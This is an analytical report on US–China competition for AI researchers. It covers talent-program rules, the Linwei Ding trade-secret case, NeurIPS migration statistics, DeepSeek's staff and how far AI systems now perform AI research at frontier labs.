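The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 now bans anyone working on a federal research grant from taking part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". A program meets the definition if it gives the scientist something of value, even just an honorary title, in return for accepting at least one of a list of objectionable terms, and if its sponsor is in a country of concern or on certain government lists. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the secretary of state can add others, according to GAO.

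The objectionable terms closely resemble what the Senate staff found in the contracts. They include:

- transferring intellectual property without permission;
- having to recruit students or other researchers to the program;
- taking a job or setting up a laboratory abroad in breach of the terms of an American grant;
- being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
- doing work that substantially duplicates a federally funded project;
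- having to hide the arrangement, or to leave the American employer or funder out of the acknowledgments.

So the ban depends on both who pays a scientist and what the scientist agrees to. A professor who earns a fee for lecturing in Beijing every summer has to disclose it, but the arrangement doesn't count as malign if it includes none of the listed terms. If the contract also requires her to send two postdocs a year, it does count as malign, and she can't hold a federal grant. The same contract with a university in Toronto wouldn't count as malign, although she would still have to disclose it.

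This is a better rule than the one that caught Hu and Tao, because scientists can know in advance which contracts they must refuse and because it is aimed at the terms that do the most harm. Scientists on federal grants must certify that they aren't in such a program, and their universities must certify that they have checked. The law also bars agencies from targeting, stigmatizing or discriminating against people because of race, ethnicity or national origin.

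The rules still leave a lot to judgment. A Chinese university that expects a visiting professor to help with recruitment may never write it down, and a scientist who reads Chinese poorly may not know what she has signed.

In 2025 and 2026 the changes were mostly administrative. Four of the five agencies that fund the most outside research had adopted common disclosure forms by August 2025, and NIH planned to follow by January 2026. University officials told GAO that the forms had made disclosure less burdensome. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy began requiring research security training. NSF is also piloting a system for judging the risk of ties that scientists have properly disclosed.

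Some safeguards have weakened. In April 2025, NASA closed the office that handled its foreign-influence reviews. GAO found in January 2026 that none of the five agencies had assessed whether its protections against discrimination worked, and that only NIH collected the data it would need to look for bias. A 2025 executive order may limit such analysis. NASA and NIH agreed to assess their protections, NSF said it would consider doing so, and the Department of Energy refused, saying it had designed its process to be fair.

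In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision that went much further, the SAFE Research Act. It would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently collaborated with certain Chinese institutions, even if they had hidden nothing. The final defense bill left it out. The provision would have punished the legal transfer of know-how, including ordinary coauthorship, and the evidence from Jia and colleagues suggests it would have harmed American science.

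### Linwei Ding

The most important AI case is a theft by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer able to train large AI models.

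Ding also had undisclosed second jobs. In 2022 a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). By 2023 he was running his own start-up in China, Zhisuan, while still working at Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

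His link to a recruitment program is that he applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai in late 2023, writing that he would help China reach "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". He had finished most of the copying by then, so the program can't have recruited him before the theft. It looks more like one of several places where he hoped to raise money for his company.

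A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft (Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). A second indictment in February 2025 raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage (Department of Justice, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*). His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

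On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria left the seven theft convictions in place. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

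The jury had heard evidence about how China uses talent plans and about the patriotic language in Ding's application. The ruling suggests that such evidence isn't enough to prove espionage. Applicants for public money naturally promise to serve the country that is paying, as an American applying to the Defense Department would.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, though each theft count carried up to ten years. Miller (2026) also reports two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In an unrelated case, an engineer who stole technology for detecting missile launches got 46 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

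Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected to it, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

The American rules on talent programs would not have stopped Ding, because they apply to people who work on federal grants and Google funded his work itself. An AI company's main protections against leaks by employees are its own security and trade secret law, and neither prevents an experienced engineer from taking a job in China and using what she remembers.

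## Where do AI researchers work now, and which way are they moving?

More leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, mostly because people who study in China increasingly stay there. Few Chinese researchers who had settled in the United States have gone back. Some of those who did are very important, but they returned to join companies or start their own, and state recruitment programs seem to have played little part.

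### China takes the lead

The best-known figures come from a series of studies of researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a selective annual machine learning conference. The think tank MacroPolo began the series in 2020, and the Carnegie Endowment took it over after MacroPolo closed in 2025. The studies count anyone with an accepted paper as an elite researcher, and anyone with an undergraduate degree from a Chinese university as Chinese-origin, whatever their nationality.

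The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who ran the latest study, traced 10,280 of those authors from their first degree to their current workplace. They used self-reported career histories from OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI tools processed the data and people checked the results.

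Of the 10,280, 4,174 worked in China and 3,514 in the United States, according to 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). Europe without Britain had 706, South Korea 487, Britain 312 and Singapore 271. The table adds figures from the 2019 conference, which come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
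| All authors: share working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| All authors: share working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| All authors: share of Chinese origin | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors: share working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin authors: share working in the US | 56% | 32% | 21% |

The trend is much more certain than the exact size of China's lead. The earlier studies used small random samples, while the latest one used everyone with a complete career history. If Chinese authors fill in their OpenReview profiles more carefully than others do, the latest study will exaggerate China's share. The Economist found in its own analysis that 51 percent of the 2025 authors had started out in China, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). That is six points below the Carnegie figure, and an error of that size could remove most of China's seven-point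 lead but would have little effect on a rise from 11 to 41 percent.

The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States grew a good deal while their share shrank, because the conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025.

The Carnegie Endowment says more Chinese graduates are probably staying because China's AI industry offers them more jobs and American visa rules have made it harder for them to leave. Ma described these reasons as both a push and a pull in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), and credited companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI with making the Chinese industry "formidable".

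The timing suggests that the shift toward working in China began before the new industry jobs there. The share of Chinese-origin authors working in China rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, before Moonshot and DeepSeek existed, and by 12 points over the next three years. During the earlier period, China and the United States both restricted travel because of the pandemic, and a 2020 American order kept out some Chinese graduate students. Industry jobs probably explain more of the later rise than of the earlier one.

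### Leading with a net loss

The study also found that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. The number of people each country started with explains why China leads despite its net loss.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Earned an undergraduate degree there | 5,903 | 1,369 |
| Left to work elsewhere | −1,847 | −155 |
| Came from elsewhere | +118 | +2,300 |
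| Work there now | 4,174 | 3,514 |

China educated more than four times as many of these researchers as the United States did, so it still has more even though almost a third of those it educated now work elsewhere. The share who now work where they were educated is 69 percent for China, 89 percent for the United States, 77 percent for South Korea and 60 percent for Europe.

About 65 percent of the researchers working in the United States did their first degree abroad, compared with less than 3 percent of those in China. Around 1,250 of the researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin, slightly more than the 1,214 who went to American colleges. Researchers of Chinese origin have increased their share of the American total by four percentage points since 2022. Although a smaller proportion of Chinese graduates now go to the United States, their share has risen because the field has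 many more Chinese graduates and a shrinking proportion of Americans.

The net figures cover moves over researchers' whole careers, not a single year. A professor who left Wuhan for Stanford in 1998 counts the same as a student who left last year, and someone who went to Stanford and then returned to Wuhan doesn't count as having moved at all. Arrivals in the United States could therefore have collapsed recently despite its net gain of 2,145.

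Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and Fortune (2026) reports that the decline sped up sharply in the past year. More scholars were still arriving than leaving.

According to the same index, the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers of any country. But Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports. The two sources probably disagree because they count different people. A count of developers includes many people who build AI products but never write a paper, while a count of active researchers may include anyone who publishes on AI, however minor the work. NeurIPS authors are a narrower group than either.

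### What the 30 to 1 ratio means

The Carnegie study puts the balance of talent flows between the United States and China at 30 to 1. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, says that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, one in China "made the opposite journey". A reader could easily misread this to mean that only one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who leave.

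The ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States with American-origin researchers working in China. The first group has about 1,250 people, so the second must have about 42. A Chinese graduate who worked at Google and then moved back to Beijing is in neither group.

When Chinese researchers return home, the ratio falls only because fewer remain in the United States. If 250 of the 1,250 went home, it would fall from 30 to about 24 without any American moving. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, and the drop since then could reflect more Americans in China, more returns or fewer Chinese arrivals in the United States.

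Some of the 42 may not be American in the usual sense. 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a Chinese founder who studied statistics at Berkeley as an undergraduate and now spends half his time in Beijing running an AI company. If he published at NeurIPS and moved to Beijing full time, the study would count him as an American who had gone to China.

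Only 118 of the 4,174 researchers working in China did their first degree elsewhere. This is good evidence that China attracts very few foreigners, even though the government has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports the same difficulty. Thousand Talents also attracted few people without Chinese ancestry, so the problem is an old one.

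### Who left the United States

To find out whether researchers are returning to China, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 2019 study, which had picked 175 NeurIPS papers at random and recorded where their 675 authors studied and worked. Of those authors, 100 were of Chinese origin and at American institutions. In 2025 the pair looked up all 100 again.

Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Among those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven large technology firms, such as Google, Meta and Nvidia.

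This is a high rate of staying for a period that included the China Initiative, the pandemic and long visa delays, and it is close to the historical rate of about 90 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang give for Chinese doctoral students. The sample was 100 researchers, though, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 80 to 92 percent. The study also classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing could count as being at an American institution.

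The 2019 group reveals little about younger researchers. Everyone in it had already published at a top conference by then, and many will have bought houses and had children in the United States since. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around them return to China. That is one person's impression, but it is three times the rate in the 2019 group. Today's students are also deciding at a time when China has far more to offer. Sheehan told the same outlet that, as recently as five or ten years earlier, China had offered few chances to do leading AI research.

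The ten who went to China were also unusually influential. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and two founded start-ups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Yang earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of widely cited papers on language models. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, when he founded Moonshot. But The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) says he chose to go back when he finished his doctorate in 2019. Apple wanted to hire him and, according to the Bloomberg report, offered to let him work from its Beijing office. He could also have had a postdoctoral post at Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled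 Yang saying that he would regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't at least try to start a company.

Moonshot was valued at $35 billion when it raised money in the summer of 2026, and it has applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Losing ten people in 100 can matter a lot if one of them builds a company like this. The published accounts of Yang's return don't mention a government award, and the same is true of Michael Yu and Samantha Du in biotech.

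### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

A founder also needs engineers, and DeepSeek's staff show that China can now train many of them itself. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (April 2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalog of research papers, to reconstruct where the 223 people listed on the company's first five papers had worked or studied. Of the 201 whose institutions they could find, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese ones, and 49 had spent time at an American one, most of them for just a year.

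A June 2026 Hoover Institution update covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share was 55.2 percent a year earlier, so it barely changed as the company grew.

The core of the team was more international. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and just ten had worked only in China. The 80 authors with some American experience also had the most citations on average, at 4,108 each. Although most of DeepSeek's staff had never left China, the company probably benefited a good deal from what others on its staff had learned abroad.

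These records contain errors that probably make DeepSeek look more international than it is. OpenAlex has to match papers to people, and many Chinese researchers share a name when it is written in the Latin alphabet. The 2025 study lists DeepSeek authors with current posts at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people building a language model in Hangzhou. It also counts Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although his known career has been in China. The 85 authors with no recorded affiliation are probably mostly young staff who had published little before, and many of them may never have left China.

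Some people on the list are not researchers. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model credits 148 people in research and engineering, 30 for labeling data, and 17 for business and compliance work. People in the last two groups are less likely to have studied abroad, so including them may raise the domestic share slightly.

The Hoover update also concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave, citing the fact that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most of them were bound to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's result is much better evidence on American retention because their sample started in the United States.

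The government's main contribution to DeepSeek was education. In the 2025 study, 53 of the 211 DeepSeek authors whose records Zegart and Johnston could examine had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes, and 21 had links to Peking University. Public universities and institutes helped the company more than a program to bring researchers home could have, since most of its researchers were already in China.

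### Companies do the hiring

The best-known recent moves from American laboratories were to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lead AI research, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that recruiters had counted more than 30 such moves in a year.

Companies are using ordinary corporate hiring methods. Headhunters in Beijing have been approaching Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI and promising Silicon Valley pay in China, according to *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. KrASIA found that Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS to recruit people who might return.

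Thirty moves a year is a small number compared with the movement between companies inside China. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's largest internet companies in the past year, and that pay for the most sought-after reached 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main AI models. About 30 of them went to Tencent, roughly as many as recruiters counted moving from the United States to all of China. Stan notes that Chinese AI and chip companies are now giving engineers shares to persuade them to stay.

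Local governments offer money, mostly to founders. Shenzhen gives eligible returnees who start companies up to 1 million yuan, and the Yizhuang district of Beijing offers housing, office space and promises of investment, according to the Bloomberg report. These offers may help someone choose between Shenzhen and Shanghai, but they are unlikely to determine whether a researcher leaves OpenAI, because a company can pay 20 times as much every year.

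Some of these researchers may still have received a state award after a company hired them. Qiming, the successor to Thousand Talents, recruits for technology industries and doesn't publish the names of its winners. Any such award was probably a bonus for a move that the company had already arranged, much like the awards to biotech founders who were already back in China.

Some reasons for returning are personal. One researcher, who had studied at MIT while his wife lived elsewhere, joined the Chinese AI company Zhipu and said on a podcast that he had gone back for her.

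The Chinese state's efforts to keep AI researchers are more visible than its efforts to recruit them. *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (2026) reports that officials have advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials also barred the two founders of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving the country while regulators examined its $2 billion sale to Meta. Reports of the travel advice date only from 2025, so the advice can't explain why so many more graduates were already staying in China in 2022.

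### What conference papers miss

Leading AI companies publish only part of their research, and some publish very little. An engineer who spends three years making model training more efficient at OpenAI or Anthropic may have the most valuable knowledge in the field without ever publishing a paper at NeurIPS.

The Carnegie ranking of institutions is based on where paper authors work, so an institution can fall in it without losing researchers. In 2022 Google was first, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. In 2025 Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST took the first three places, and Google, in seventh, was the only company left in the top ten. Google was still a major employer of AI researchers, but Chinese universities wrote many more papers, and companies may have decided to publish less as the research became more commercially valuable.

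Counting only researchers who publish probably makes the American position look weaker than it is, because the companies with the strongest models are American. But Chinese companies also employ people who publish nothing, and nobody seems to have counted such staff in both countries.

The few figures on Chinese researchers at American laboratories vary widely. The Economist found that 15 percent of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, while a leaked list suggested that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. About 36 percent of NeurIPS authors in the United States are of Chinese origin, so the conference may be a poor guide to who works at any particular company.

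Using the undergraduate degree as "a rough proxy" for origin, as Sheehan and Zhuang describe it, also misses some researchers who return home. A Chinese citizen who goes home after college in Britain counts as someone from Britain who left. The error will grow as more Chinese families can afford to send their children abroad for college.

Many NeurIPS authors are still students. The 2019 study counted doctoral students under the country where they were studying, and the Carnegie Endowment says it kept that method. A Tsinghua graduate in the third year of a doctorate at MIT is probably counted among the 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States, though she may not have decided where to look for a job.

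## How far do the biotech results carry over to forecasts about AI?

The biotech evidence is a good guide to what makes a recruited AI researcher productive, but a poor guide to how long results take. It also suggests that forecasts of where AI expertise will be should start with students, because recruitment moves too few people to change the totals much. Any such forecast is uncertain mainly because AI systems now do part of the research.

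| Finding from biotech | What is different in AI | Does the finding carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits did better mainly because they got money and staff | The scarce input is compute, which costs much more | Yes, more strongly |
| Awards attracted young scientists who had no laboratory of their own | Companies do most of the hiring and pay far more than an award | Only partly, and mostly for universities |
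| Products took ten years or more | A new company can release a strong model within two years | No, it reverses |
| Know-how passed mainly between people who worked closely together | Researchers publish many methods, but companies keep the newest ones secret | Weakly for published methods, fully for secret ones |
| The leading founders returned without a government award | The best-known returnee founder in AI seems to have done the same | Yes, so far |

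### Compute in place of a laboratory

China's young recruits outperformed their peers as heads of laboratories, and money and staff explained at least half of the difference. AI researchers who want to train large models depend even more on their employer's resources. A biologist can set up a decent laboratory with a start-up grant, but training a large language model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks.

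The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, according to the company's December 2024 paper. DeepSeek valued this at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. As a rough comparison, the largest start-up grant in the youth branch of Thousand Talents was 3 million yuan, or about $420,000. At the same price, that would buy 210,000 chip-hours, or 7.5 percent of DeepSeek's run. So a grant that was generous in biology would support useful university research on small models, but it wouldn't produce a competitor to DeepSeek.

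Chinese companies can't always buy the compute they need, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had gaps in its knowledge compared with the best closed models because it was trained with less compute. It's easier for a company to blame a lack of compute than its staff, but the explanation is believable, since models generally have broader knowledge when they are trained with more compute.

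A shortage of chips lowers what most recruits can achieve in China, because they can run fewer experiments there than at Google or OpenAI. But it makes the few people who can get the same result with fewer chips more valuable. In February 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), needed only about half the compute of the standard one. Someone who finds a saving like that helps a company that can't buy more chips as much as a second data center would.

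However, some AI research is mostly theory, and China's recruits in mathematics and theoretical physics gained no advantage over their peers. A grant of 3 million yuan might make little difference to AI theorists, who could be equally productive almost anywhere.

### Awards and salaries

Most of the young scientists who accepted Chinese awards had no faculty post abroad, and the award gave them a laboratory years sooner. Few leading AI researchers are in that position. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of researchers who can command very high pay and choose among companies. Employers find it almost as hard to keep them as to hire them, even with large salaries, prestigious titles and plenty of compute.

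Government subsidies and lower living costs make Chinese offers more attractive, but American companies still generally pay much more and offer better working hours, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Financial Radars. A city's new bonus for AI returnees is therefore unlikely to change much.

Universities may be different. In the Carnegie Endowment's follow-up, five of the ten researchers who had left American institutions for China became professors. A new professor of computer science needs students and a secure post just as a biologist does, and Chinese universities can offer both. Awards could well matter for these professors, though nobody seems to have compared AI professors who accepted one with those who declined.

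Retention also has to be measured differently for AI. When Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins left their institute in Singapore, they left the country too. An engineer who leaves ByteDance for Tencent takes her knowledge to another Chinese company, so it stays in China. Axios compares the leading AI companies to a single, tightly connected ecosystem. High turnover among them may help a country, because it spreads know-how that companies try to keep to themselves. Counting how many recruits are still with their first employer after three years could make a successful AI recruitment program look like a failure.

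### Months instead of decades

BeOne took 15 years to make its first annual profit, whereas investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion three years after Yang Zhilin founded it. That valuation doesn't show that Moonshot was profitable, but by then the company had released several models that people around the world were using.

AI companies are faster than biotech companies partly because they don't need clinical trials. They also don't have to wait for a market, as Chinese drug companies did until the national insurance list opened up, because anyone with an internet connection can be a customer. One of the main reasons returnees were so useful in biotech was that they knew American regulators and buyers, and this doesn't carry over to AI. An AI engineer with ten years in California knows a lot about training models, but that knowledge is easier to find elsewhere.

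The same speed makes knowledge go out of date. Someone who learned to develop antibodies in Boston in 2005 could still use most of those skills in 2015, but an engineer who left a leading AI company in 2022 missed most of what the industry has since learned about training models to reason step by step. Much of a recruit's specialized knowledge should therefore be useful within about two years or not at all. Recruits in the youth branch of Thousand Talents published less for three years before they pulled ahead, and that would be far too long to wait for an AI recruit.

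Training a researcher still takes about ten years, though, from the first year of university to the end of a doctorate. DeepSeek could grow quickly because Chinese universities had already trained the people it hired. A country that starts expanding its computer science departments now will have few new researchers before the 2030s. A government that wants AI expertise sooner has to recruit people who are already trained, even though that works only on a small scale.

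### What anyone can read

Biotech recruits passed on know-how mainly to people who worked closely with them, because much of it was hard to write down. But AI researchers post a great deal of theirs as papers, code and sometimes complete models, and a competent engineer in another country can run the code and models the same day.

Recent Chinese models show how quickly methods spread without anyone changing jobs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't publish the method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a paper explaining how it was trained. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used a design similar to that of DeepSeek's V3, released seven months earlier. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, described Muon,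 an algorithm for training models, online in late 2024, and Moonshot had tested it on large models within a few months.

Citation research offers similar evidence. The Hoover Institution update found that the median DeepSeek researcher had 681 citations in 2026, up from 249 a year earlier, and attributed part of the rise to how quickly other researchers had taken up the company's 2025 work. Direct cooperation has also continued despite official tensions. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Apple, Google, Intel and Salesforce have all written widely read papers with Chinese organizations since 2018. Microsoft has co-written at least 92 important ones, more than any other company.

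The Carnegie Endowment describes the result as a regular cycle in which, every few months, an American company releases the best model yet and a Chinese model with public weights follows close behind.

But the newest methods are secret, and there is good evidence that they're valuable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company has a commercial interest in treating a lot as confidential, but it evidently believes that competitors could use what its staff know.

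Biotech's lesson about tacit knowledge should hold for people who have recently helped to train a leading model. They know which promising ideas failed, and that can save a new employer months of compute. The lesson is much weaker for the typical conference author, whose best ideas are already online. Even secret methods may give only a short lead. DeepSeek caught up with o1 although most of its staff had never worked outside China, and just knowing that the approach worked probably helped them a great deal.

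### What China's rising share is made of

China's share of elite AI researchers is roughly the share who come from China multiplied by the fraction of those who stay there. Both figures come from the Carnegie studies.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Chinese origin | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Home retention | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| The two multiplied | 11% | 26% | 39% |
| Actual share working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |

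The small gaps between the last two rows come from rounding and from the few researchers who moved to China after studying elsewhere.

China's share rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2025. At the 2022 retention rate of 57 percent, the 11-point increase in the share of Chinese origin would have added about 6 points, and higher retention accounts for the other 7. If the calculation changes retention first, retention adds only 5.5 points and origin adds 7.6. The safest conclusion is that about half of the rise came from each.

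Neither half measures recruitment. The origin half reflects how many students Chinese universities educate and how many of them later publish at NeurIPS. The retention half counts returnees together with people who never left China.

Suppose that 10 percent of all the Chinese-origin researchers who had settled in the United States returned to China, as in the group followed from 2019. The 1,250 or so in the 2025 sample who still work in the United States would then be the remaining 90 percent of about 1,390 people, so about 140 would have returned. That is 2.4 percent of the 5,903 researchers in the sample who went to college in China. Even if nobody had returned before 2022, returns on this scale would explain only about 2 of the 12 percentage points by which home retention rose.

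The return rate could be higher among students who have just finished their doctorates. If 30 percent went back, as one doctoral student in Texas guessed, the same calculation gives about 540 returnees, or 9 percent of the 5,903. Most of them would almost certainly have been in China anyway, because students were already returning in 2022. More of the increase therefore probably came from people who never left, but a survey of where each author earned a doctorate would settle the question.

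### Thirty people and one founder

NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors, so one percentage point is about 257 people. Recruiters saw about 30 people move from American laboratories in a year. If all of them published at NeurIPS, which is unlikely, they would raise China's share of authors by about 0.12 of a point. Recruiters surely miss some moves, but even 300 a year would add only 1.2 points.

China's actual share rose by 14 points in three years. At the size of the 2025 conference, that increase equals about 3,600 authors, or 1,200 a year, 40 times the number of moves that recruiters reported.

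The worst fault of a head count may be that it treats all these people as equal. Yang Zhilin counts as one researcher, or 0.004 of a percentage point, but his company released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that anyone could download. If three of the 30 people who moved were each worth 100 ordinary conference authors, the group would be worth 327 authors, or about 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.12. Nobody knows the right multiple, but some researchers' pay suggests that companies think theirs is large.

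DeepSeek's staff list also suggests that a small group matters most, since the core team stayed the same size while the number of authors grew by more than half.

Moonshot would not exist without Yang, but China would still have DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, which all make strong models. Fewer people could have replaced Michael Yu and Xiaodong Wang when they returned to Chinese biotech, because very few people in the country had ever developed a new drug. Losing one returnee would therefore probably have hurt Chinese biotech in 2010 more than it would hurt Chinese AI in 2026. Moonshot was still an important addition, because competition between strong companies pushes each of them to improve, and because its work on Muon was useful to everyone who trains models.

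A forecaster should therefore track the total number of researchers separately from the few dozen people who could lead a major model or a company. Recruitment barely changes the total, but a single move by one of those few dozen can matter. That group is much harder to forecast, since few people would have included Yang, who was a new doctoral graduate when he went home.

### If AI does much of the research

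All of these calculations assume that human researchers remain the scarce input. That assumption is getting weaker.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for the public to track how much AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to ITHome's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which AI leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude did no type of work entirely without people, but it was at least an active collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

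Anthropic got these numbers by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorting them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because a model may misjudge how much of the work it is doing. The change from 1 to 26 percent in six months is more reliable, as long as Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

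Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month later, seemed to report the opposite. It found no significant overall acceleration of Google's AI research. It said that AI was automating some parts of the work, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited its new model's unusually good score to more compute and to investment in the organization. But on November 29 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

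These statements conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of the work, while Google was measuring speed. Suppose the shares of work are also shares of time, and AI does its 26 percent instantly. The other 74 percent takes as long as before, so the whole job goes 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). In practice the gain would be smaller, because people have to check the results and wait for experiments. A company can therefore hand over a quarter of its research to AI and see only a modest change in speed. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking several weeks after the report, about a period in which his company had released models faster. People tend to emphasize different things in a safety report than in a newspaper interview, and neither source gives a number for the effect of AI.

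METR's study is better evidence on speed because outsiders did it with access to internal data and staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and that AI was responsible for much of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If AI does 26 percent of the work instantly, Anthropic would have to do the rest about one and a half times as fast to double its overall speed, which is possible because Claude collaborates on most of it.

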